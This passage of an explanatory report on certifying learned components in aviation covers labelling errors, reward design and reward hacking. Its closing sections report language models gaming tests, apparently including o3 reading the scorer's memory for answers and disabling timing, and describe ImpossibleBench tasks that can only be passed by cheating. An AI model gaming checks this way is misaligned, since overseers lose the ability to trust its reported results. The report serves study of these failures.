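where *b*(*x*) is the error due to the labelling rule and ε is the annotators' random error, which averages zero. In this example *b*(*x*) is −300 metres for displaced thresholds and 0 for the rest. With enough data, a flexible model that minimises squared error learns to predict *y*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). It averages out the random errors and keeps the systematic one. Since the test labels contain the same *b*(*x*), it cancels when engineers compare the predictions with them.

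Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect on the score. Suppose the annotators had used the right rule but randomly misplaced 1,000 of the 10,000 test labels by 300 metres in either direction. A model that found the real threshold in 97 percent of images would disagree with nearly all the misplaced labels and score about 87 percent. Someone would investigate because a good component appeared to fail, whereas the faulty rule makes a bad component appear to pass.

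LM-11 requires the applicant to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when its training data change slightly, for example through noise or wrong labels. This would show whether a few careless labels can substantially change the model. The analysis would not detect a mistaken labelling rule that every annotator follows, because the rule causes no variation in the labels.

### Why more data doesn't help

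EASA wants evidence that a model will perform as well in operation as it did in development. Under LM-04, the applicant has to give a limit on the difference between the two error rates, known as a generalisation bound. One example that EASA gives for this difference, *G*, has the form

*G* < √[(*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million images, a *d* of 10,000 and a δ of 5 percent, the limit is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points. That is too loose to be useful, and EASA notes that bounds for large models such as neural networks usually are, unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

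A large separate test set gives a much tighter limit. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the test score within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence. The landing camera's output differed from the label in 3 percent of the test images, so the company could state with that confidence that the mismatch rate in operation will be below 4.4 percent, even though the component will give pilots a bad distance in about 12.7 percent of images.

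The mathematics is correct. Both the bound and the test score concern disagreement with the labels that this company's annotators would produce. Testing on a million images instead would shrink the uncertainty to about 0.14 points but would not change the 300-metre error.

Separate test data also won't reveal a mistake in the annotation guide if the training data was labelled from the same guide. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to have no data points in common with the sets used in training. This stops a model from passing by memorising its answers, but the labels in every set can still contain the same mistake.

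### What could catch a bad labelling rule

An assessor could ask where the test labels came from and whether the company can check some of them by other means. Runway thresholds have surveyed coordinates, and an aircraft can record its own position by satellite. If 10 percent of images show displaced thresholds, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one, and the 300-metre discrepancy would be easy to notice. If only one image in 1,000 shows a displaced threshold, the company would need to check about 3,000 images for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

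Someone would then have to take the discrepancy seriously. Engineers routinely clean data before training, and EASA's guidance allows them to keep, cap or remove outliers, depending on the effect on data quality. A few labels that are exactly 300 metres out could look like faulty records. If an engineer deletes them and their images, the evidence of the discrepancy is lost too. However, EASA does list errors from removing "presupposed outliers" among those the applicant should look for.

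Flight tests could also reveal the problem, because they compare the estimate with the real runway, but a test campaign visits few airports. If the ODD lists displaced thresholds as a parameter, the testers know to include a runway that has one. It would be cheaper to show a pilot the annotation guide before anyone labels an image and ask whether the corners of the pavement are what matters.

Even with correct labels, the requirement would be incomplete. If displaced thresholds appear in 1 percent of images, a model that gets all of them wrong and is right on 97 percent of the rest still scores about 96 percent against the real thresholds. It meets the 95 percent requirement but fails on every approach to a runway with a displaced threshold. The company also needs to know which types of runway are important and set a minimum score for each.

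Labels are hardest to check independently when no better source of truth exists. An applicant can compare a runway label with a survey, or cut open a few aircraft parts to see whether inspectors missed a crack. For a system that judges whether a pilot's workload is too high, the only available check may be more opinions. The applicant can ask experts who haven't seen the annotation guide to label a sample, then examine the cases where they disagree with the guide. Agreement is weaker evidence, because people with the same training may share the same mistake.

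### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation. The terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as its basis. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It says the proposal consists of detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act and are meant to maintain the current level of safety.

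The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and applies to both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which does not. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* adds that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. The public could comment on the first proposal until March 2026. In September, Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

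On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which it describes as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, but EASA still listed the document as a proposal in early December.

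An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. According to the post, EASA treats the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers can't connect each output of a neural network to a rule, but they can show that the input was within the conditions they designed the network for. Every image of a displaced threshold in the landing-camera example would pass that check, because each shows a paved runway in clear weather during the day.

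Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, a single document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been preparing it since 2019. It is meant to fill the gap between ARP4754B, which would still govern the system, and DO-178C, which would still govern conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, limits the first issue to supervised learning that stops before the component enters service. It would apply to airborne components up to development assurance level C.

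The slides place responsibility for requirements at the system level and leave the existing standards there unchanged. They also state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This rule is workable if the engineer has the right threshold and trustworthy labels, but meeting a threshold, as the landing camera did, does not establish either.

By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on the draft from SAE's first ballot, and it hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

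Until then, the draft's main protection against the unknown is its limit on how critical a learned component may be. If the functional hazard assessment leads to a level above C, the applicant can't use the standard. If the assessment is right, this should keep the first learned components away from functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which usually leads to level C, which the draft allows.

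## Writing a reward function and checking it against requirements

Unlike the landing camera, a reinforcement-learning agent learns from a reward rather than labels. The reward function is often only a few lines long, so an assessor can read it quickly. But reading it doesn't show what behaviour training will produce, so someone has to train the agent and watch it to find out.

### The reward is part of the design

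It is tempting to treat the reward as the specification of a learned agent. For certification it is more useful to treat it as a design choice, like the size of a neural network. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, builds on a distinction that Singh, Lewis and Barto drew in 2009. The reward is what the agent learns to maximise, and the "fitness" is how the designer judges the trained agent. Designing a reward then means solving

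*R*\* ∈ argmax E[*F*(*A*(*R*))]

where *R* is a candidate reward, *A*(*R*) is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that training produces with it, *F* is the fitness, and E averages over chance. The reward matters only through the policy it produces. A robot hand might earn points for approaching a cube, touching it and raising it, although the designer cares only about how reliably it picks the cube up.

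In certification, the written requirements take the place of *F*. Engineers may use an odd-looking reward if the resulting policy meets every requirement. As with the hospital robot, verification can catch a bad reward only if a requirement covers the bad behaviour it causes.

### How large should a collision penalty be?

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points per collision and gets nothing for standing still. A policy that crashes once every 101 km earns 101 points and loses 100 over that distance, so it scores higher than staying parked.

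More generally, a car that has one collision every *d* kilometres, with a penalty of *C* points, earns on average

1 − *C*/*d*

points per kilometre. This is positive whenever *d* is greater than *C*. The penalty is therefore also a distance, namely how far the car must drive between collisions before the reward prefers driving to parking.

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. For parking to score higher than driving whenever the car would crash more often than that, the designer needs a crash penalty of 800,000 points, 8,000 times the original. If the car should drive only when it is ten times safer than people, the penalty has to be 8 million points.

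Even the 800,000-point penalty doesn't make a car drive as safely as it can, because the reward lets it trade its safety margin for speed. A car that crashes once in 8 million km at 80 km/h has a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour. Speeding up to 100 km/h earns it 20 more points an hour. At 800,000 points per collision, those points offset an extra risk of up to 1 in 40,000 per hour, so the car could more than triple its hourly risk and still increase its expected reward.

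Designers may choose smaller penalties to make learning easier. Under the larger penalty, a beginner that crashes every kilometre would lose 799,999 points per kilometre and soon learn to stay parked instead of learning to drive. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a general tension between rewards that match the designer's intent, which can be hard to learn from, and rewards that are easy to learn from, which may lead the agent to do something else.

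A car trained with the 100-point penalty would fail a requirement of at most one collision per 800,000 km within a few hours of simulated driving. A second requirement, that the car completes its trips, is also needed because a parked car would meet the first. Neither requirement would catch a car that brakes so abruptly that other drivers swerve off the road, because the car itself hits nothing and arrives on time.

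### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, first released in 2021, Brad Knox and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to rewards from research papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined the rewards with eight checks, which an assessor could use without training anything.

| Check | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for particular ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as for results? |
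| Preference order | Does it rank whole trips as people would? |
| Risk tolerance | At what collision rate does it become indifferent between driving and not driving? |
| Loopholes | Can the agent collect points by behaviour nobody wants? |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something people care about? |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same thing twice? |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved acceptably? |
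| Incomplete description | Have they left out details such as discounting or when an episode ends? |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its starting point with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but most of the reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher score. They also calculated the collision rate at which each reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. Even under the strictest one, that rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

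Researchers designed these rewards mostly to show that an algorithm could learn to drive in a simulator, and they were not seeking regulatory approval for the cars. Still, their papers had passed peer review at leading venues, and Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. It would be unwise to assume that an applicant's engineers will notice such flaws unprompted.

The checks compare a reward with what people want, so they can also find faults that verification would miss, if the reviewer thinks of the missing attribute or the loophole.

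### A delivery vehicle assessed with AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) works through a whole assurance process for an agent trained by reward. It adapts AMLAS, a six-stage method that the University of York designed for building safety arguments for components trained by supervised learning. The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in eight unsafe zones.

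**Stage 1** allocates safety requirements to the component. The vehicle has three:

- It reaches its destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The 60 percent figure comes from "domain knowledge" and the 20 steps from a structured hazard study. AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the overall system's safety case. AMLAS-RL keeps this stage unchanged. The assumption is at least explicit, so an assessor knows to ask for the system safety case. The remaining five stages can't make up for a safety case that gives no good reason to tolerate failure on 40 percent of missions.

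The collision requirement is ambiguous. Imrie and colleagues evidently mean that the chance of a collision is at most 10 percent, and they test it per mission. Taken literally, though, the requirement could mean that the vehicle avoids the obstacle on only one mission in ten. "On any mission" could also refer to all of the vehicle's missions together. In random tests the vehicle collided on 5.4 percent of missions, well within the per-mission limit. Over two missions, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.946², or about 10.5 percent, so if the limit covers all missions together, the vehicle would exceed it by the second mission.

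**Stage 2** translates these requirements into ones that the learning engineers can use. Since the agent controls the whole vehicle, Imrie and colleagues carry them over as they are. They warn the engineers, however, that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions work against the aim of reaching the goal. One way to handle such a conflict is to subtract penalties from the reward. Another is to train the agent under a constraint:

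maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *L*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *c*ₜ is a separate cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the mission, setting *L* to 0.1 puts the per-mission collision limit directly into training. Nobody has to guess how many points a collision is worth, but a wrong limit would also go directly into training.

**Stage 3** of ordinary AMLAS deals with data. An agent generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL instead calls for one plan for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system, so they can't tune the reward to the verification tests.

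**Stage 4** is where the engineers write the reward. They may train several candidate agents with different rewards and keep whichever best meets the requirements, which fits the view of the reward as a design choice. Imrie and colleagues used this one:

reward = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone − 10 for a collision

The factor β scales the reward for progress. Without discounting, the progress rewards over a whole mission add up to β times the difference between the starting and final distances, whatever route the vehicle takes. Driving in circles therefore earns no net progress reward, so this reward has no loophole like the one that kept OpenAI's boat circling in a lagoon.

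But the formula has no bonus for arriving and no term for energy. A vehicle that stops just short of the goal collects nearly all the progress points. In the developers' 1,000 test missions, 60.2 percent reached the goal and about 7.6 percent ended in a collision. The remaining third or so must have run out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the original 250 units left, so the vehicle usually had plenty of energy left when it reached the goal. The missing terms may partly explain why so many other missions ran out.

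The weights also reflect a judgement that appears in none of the requirements. The penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 100 steps in unsafe zones. The agent could therefore increase its expected reward by accepting a collision risk of up to 30 percent to avoid 30 such steps, and that risk is three times the limit for a mission. Only testing can show whether the trained vehicle takes such risks.

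In **Stage 5** the separate team carried out its verification plan. It ran 500 missions with random starting positions and another 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used data from 5,000 further missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it analysed with a program called PRISM.

| | Limit | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
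|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but then failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the engineers should return to Stage 3 and reconsider the plans. The separate team found this weakness because it chose difficult situations and checked the requirements directly, regardless of the total reward.

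The passes are less certain than they look. With 500 missions, a success rate of 60.8 percent has a margin of error of about four points, so the true rate could be below 60. The margin for the 57.6 percent result is slightly wider, so the true rate there could be above 60. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the results are averages. If 80 percent of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and the other 20 percent spent 60, the average would be 16, yet one mission in five would break the limit. To check this requirement, a tester needs to count the missions that exceed 20 steps.

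In **Stage 6**, engineers integrate the component into the complete system. Imrie and colleagues suggest watching for reward hacking here, and give the example of a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. A reversing vehicle could meet all three requirements, and the reward is the same for progress in either direction. Someone would notice the fault only if they watched the vehicle and knew how the goods were packed. AMLAS-RL allows for this by asking for scenarios that cover the wider delivery task. It also acknowledges that reward hacking may reveal a lack of detail in the safety requirements, in which case the engineers return to an earlier stage.

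### What aviation guidance asks about rewards

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, but EASA's related material gives little idea of what an applicant should show about a reward. EASA's September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators suggests questions to put to applicants, none of which mentions a reward. The questions include what the system should not be used for, how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and how the applicant will detect unexpected behaviour in service.

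Issue 02's request that applicants relate their loss function to their performance metrics would adapt easily to reward functions. An assessor could ask which requirement each term in the reward serves and which requirements have no term. For the York vehicle, the assessor would see straight away that nothing in the reward represents energy.

In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (2024), Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology proposed certification requirements for reinforcement learning before EASA had addressed it. They sort applications into four levels, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones, and specify what an applicant should show at each. At level D the applicant only has to declare that the training environment fairly represents the real one. At level A the agent must train in a safe real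 environment or a highly faithful simulation, and the applicant must test every range of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues make proposals about the learning algorithm, the environment, the agent, its actions, hazards and later updates. They don't ask for evidence about the reward, although they explain that the algorithm maximises it. They also list documents that a reinforcement-learning applicant should submit, including network weights and the code for the simulated training conditions. That code might include the reward, but the applicant doesn't have to justify it.

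Some of the other evidence could still expose a bad reward. Applicants have to map states to actions and show that the agent takes no forbidden action. At the higher levels, they must also show that it doesn't pass through a temporary "bad" state on the way to a good one. These checks would catch a car that cuts across a pavement to save time, provided somebody had classified the pavement as forbidden. They would help less if the reward set the wrong priorities without leading the car to do anything forbidden.

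### An air traffic agent

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which manages en route air traffic in the UK, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has trained agents to direct simulated aircraft, and its work shows how much operational knowledge goes into a reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about the project, describes a three-part reward for keeping aircraft near their planned routes, keeping them apart, and avoiding too many instructions.

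*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath et al., 2026) explains why the third component is there. A controller who wants a 30-degree turn gives one instruction, whereas an agent that works in small steps might give three instructions of 10 degrees each. Every extra instruction takes up radio time and adds to the pilot's workload. A penalty on instructions encourages the agent to give them in short bursts, which separate software combines into a single clearance. Much of the earlier research left out the goal of limiting instructions. An agent trained without it could keep aircraft perfectly separated but give too many instructions to be useful to a controller.

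Carvell and colleagues also criticise an earlier reward that penalised only actual losses of separation. Suppose two aircraft 35 nautical miles apart are flying straight at each other at 450 knots each. They close at 15 miles a minute and will break the 5-mile minimum in two minutes. An agent that turns them with ten seconds to spare receives no penalty, but a blocked radio channel at that moment could lead to a collision. Controllers are expected to work so that aircraft will stay separated even without further instructions. Carvell and colleagues make this one of their agent's goals.

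Verification would not have caught the earlier fault if the requirement had omitted the same part of controllers' training as the reward did. "Aircraft shall remain at least 5 nautical miles apart" sounds complete, but the agent that turns aircraft late complies with it.

The Bluebird team set the weights of its reward by iterative testing. According to the teaching case, different weights produce noticeably different behaviour. In an imagined future trial, the agent advises a controller handling live traffic. An unnecessarily sharp turn might result from how the weights balance keeping to the route against keeping a safe distance, and the controller couldn't discover that from the traffic on the screen. The teaching case recommends documenting the reasons for each weight. It also raises but does not answer the question of how a safety case should address the trustworthiness of the reward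 itself.

The way the project assesses its agents may be part of the answer. Its Machine Basic Training framework adapts the course that NATS uses for human trainees, and certified assessors grade agents by the same standards. The assessors know what good control looks like and have no stake in the reward. An assessor who saw aircraft turned away at the last moment would presumably object, even if the written separation requirement allowed it.

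### Designing rewards by trial and error

Adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well is normal practice. The engineers who built ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, tuned its costs in a similar way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues found through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with that algorithm and badly with another. Switching algorithms can therefore invalidate the certification evidence for a reward, even if the reward itself is unchanged.

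Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards for a small game in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different places. The experts typically gave each situation points according to how good they judged it to be, but a learning algorithm maximises the total points over time.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the approach fails. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each step when it is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is thirsty. These points rank the situations correctly, and a reviewer who checked them one situation at a time would find nothing wrong. If the agent eats for 10 steps, walks to the water for 6 while thirsty, and walks back for another 6 while hungry, it earns 14.8 points in 22 steps, or about 0.67 per step. But if it stays beside the water and drinks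 whenever it needs to, it earns nearly 0.8 per step and never eats.

Language models now do much of this work. Usually, a model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent with each, and the model revises the best one using the results. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed an initial check, but the success rates of the agents trained with them ranged from 0 to 89 percent.

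The study compared six such methods and tested 30 variations in how they work. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as giving the model a summary of the training results. Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. The researchers then combined a few simple choices to build two methods that outscored all six.

Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their ratings of success correlated fairly well with the benchmark scores for a set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for a simulated humanoid robot (0.26). Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid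 hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these scored about as well. In another simulation, a robot scored highly at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object.

The only two raters were both authors of the study, so their ratings are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the backward hop and the force on the arm are recognizable as failures without a survey. Better methods for searching over rewards raised the benchmark scores, but the benchmarks left out things that any patient would have mentioned.

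Automated search also makes it easier to pass a test by luck. Suppose a team tries 50 rewards for the York vehicle, and every resulting agent has a true success rate of 57 percent. If the team tests each agent on 500 missions, the scores will scatter by about two points either side of 57 percent, and the best of the 50 will typically score about 62 percent. That agent appears to meet the 60 percent requirement, although it is no better than the others. On a fresh set of missions, it would probably score about 57 percent.

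York's hidden verification plan provides a fresh test only the first time it is used. Under AMLAS-RL, engineers return to an earlier stage whenever an agent fails, and each failure tells them something about the hidden tests. After several rounds, they may have fitted the reward to those tests as well. An assessor should therefore ask how many rewards the team tried, and whether the final agent faced any test that had not already helped to reject an earlier agent.

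## Testing whether a learned system games its objective

A human programmer who receives a badly worded requirement can usually guess what the customer wants, and few programmers look for the easiest behaviour that technically complies. The Volkswagen engineers whose diesel software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test were an exception. A learning algorithm, by contrast, keeps searching for whatever raises the score. The faults that matter most in an objective are therefore those that raise the score when exploited, because the algorithm finds them.

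Suppose one in 10,000 of a delivery robot's possible behaviours exploits a loophole that earns the top score. An engineer who picks a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the score has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the loophole. An algorithm that tries behaviours at random and keeps the highest scorer has about a 1 percent chance after 100 tries, 63 percent after 10,000 and over 99 percent after 50,000. The danger of an ordinary software fault depends on how often normal use triggers it, but the danger of a loophole also depends on how extensively the algorithm has searched.

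METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) roughly compares people with models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid people to score as highly as they could on the software tasks it gives to models. It knew of only one person who had cheated in the way the models did, though people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

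Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this worry into a mathematical question. Let *R*₁ be the true reward, which measures what people want, and *R*₂ the proxy that the agent learns from. *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) are the average totals that a policy π earns under each. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

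A proxy reward can be hacked if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π would raise the proxy score but lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are "unhackable".

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. The kitchen is the only room the robot can neglect without losing proxy points, and it is worth no more than either of the others. If the kitchen were worth 3 points to the owner, the same proxy would be hackable, because it would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points to the owner) above cleaning only the kitchen (3 points).

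The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can vary how often it cleans. One policy might clean the attic on 60 percent of days and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50 percent of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 points a day and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 0.6 from the first and 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in that range exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all of them. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the result.

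Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different behaviour. If a hospital robot can choose only among 20 fixed routes, engineers could have ward staff rank the routes, then check whether the reward reverses the order of any of the 190 pairs. The engineers would still have to find the proxy themselves, and they couldn't list every possible policy for a neural network that sets a steering angle many times a second.

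The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions and that a reward can express what people want. Its definition of "hackable" is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, though no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. Since nearly every practical reward is hackable in this sense, the label doesn't help an assessor tell good rewards from bad ones.

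*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is easier to apply. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. For certification, the base policy could be the pilot or the conventional software that the learned component would replace. The assessor still needs a way to measure the true reward.

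*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small flaw in a reward can do a lot of harm. In its example, an agent earns a large reward at its final goal, then has to wait a long time before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives one-twentieth of that reward at an intermediate state on the way. If the final goal gives 100 points and each full cycle takes 50 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 2 points per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent never goes on to the final goal.

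### What happens to the things an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make a more specific prediction for incomplete objectives. They consider a world where people value several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. They prove that if a system optimises the proxy until it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still trade what was left of an omitted attribute for more of something in the proxy.

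They illustrate this with a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The figures below use an invented starting point, a minimum of zero for each attribute, and a system that moves resources evenly.

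| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the service started with too little revenue and engagement. A tester who measured the true value partway through would see an improvement and might conclude that the objective was sound. Further optimisation leaves the service worse than when it started.

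Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing any attribute to extremes eventually becomes impossible or not worthwhile. This holds for any optimisation algorithm.

These assumptions hold only partly in a certified component. Engineers can limit how far an omitted attribute falls by restricting what the component can do. Boeing's first version of MCAS, for example, could do much less harm than the later one because it could not move the stabiliser as far. Training also often stops well short of the proxy's maximum. Some attributes don't compete at all; for instance, a landing camera gains no accuracy from a colder cabin. But if the camera's loss is an average over all images, training will trade accuracy on rare runways for accuracy on common ones.

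Two remedies work in the model. The system can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but that is hard to require when nobody has listed them. Or people can revise the proxy at regular intervals, before the system has moved far, each time including the attributes they currently care about most. A developer can do this before applying for approval, but each later revision would change the certified product and could require new evidence.

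### Rising scores and falling quality

The rise and fall in the table also occurs in experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who wrote flawed proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

In the same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it from a limited number of its ratings. They then optimised answers to score highly on the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while those from the original model rose and then fell.

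The simplest method they tried was to generate many answers and keep the one that the imitation scored highest. Write *d* for a measure of how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. The gain in the judge's score was then roughly

*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. An assessor can't calculate the peak in advance without an independent judge from which to estimate α and β.

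These curves are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and old, but newer reward models can still score the wrong answer higher. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the model. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. For one type of alteration, "hedge stripping", one model did so in only 21 percent of pairs, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of alteration.

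A harmless case from 2026 shows how such a flaw can reach a finished product. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it unintentionally scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how models learned to mention creatures and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit. Users could see the goblins, but it would be harder to notice a reward model that favoured slightly overconfident answers.

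### Language models that cheat on tests

METR's 2025 report was about models that write software, mainly OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which had already been calculated there, and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, but in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set. METR suspected that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because models could read the whole scoring function. It also noted that the RE-Bench tasks might be harder, and it used different methods to look for cheating in the two sets.

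Unlike the boat-racing agent that circled for points, which had no concept of a race, o3 could often recognise what its users wanted. When METR asked it whether the graphics-chip plan matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. Instructions had little effect on one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when told not to cheat and 95 percent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each prompt, those differences could be due to chance.

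METR points out that its scores were not rewards, since o3 had already finished training. It interprets the cheating as a habit that had been rewarded during training and carried over to similar tasks. If that is right, closing a loophole in the test doesn't remove the habit, and an assessor needs to ask about the rewards used in training as well as the system's behaviour during the test.

A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating. It uses existing tasks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. In a simplified example, the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The instructions told models to follow the specification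 and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had violated its instructions.

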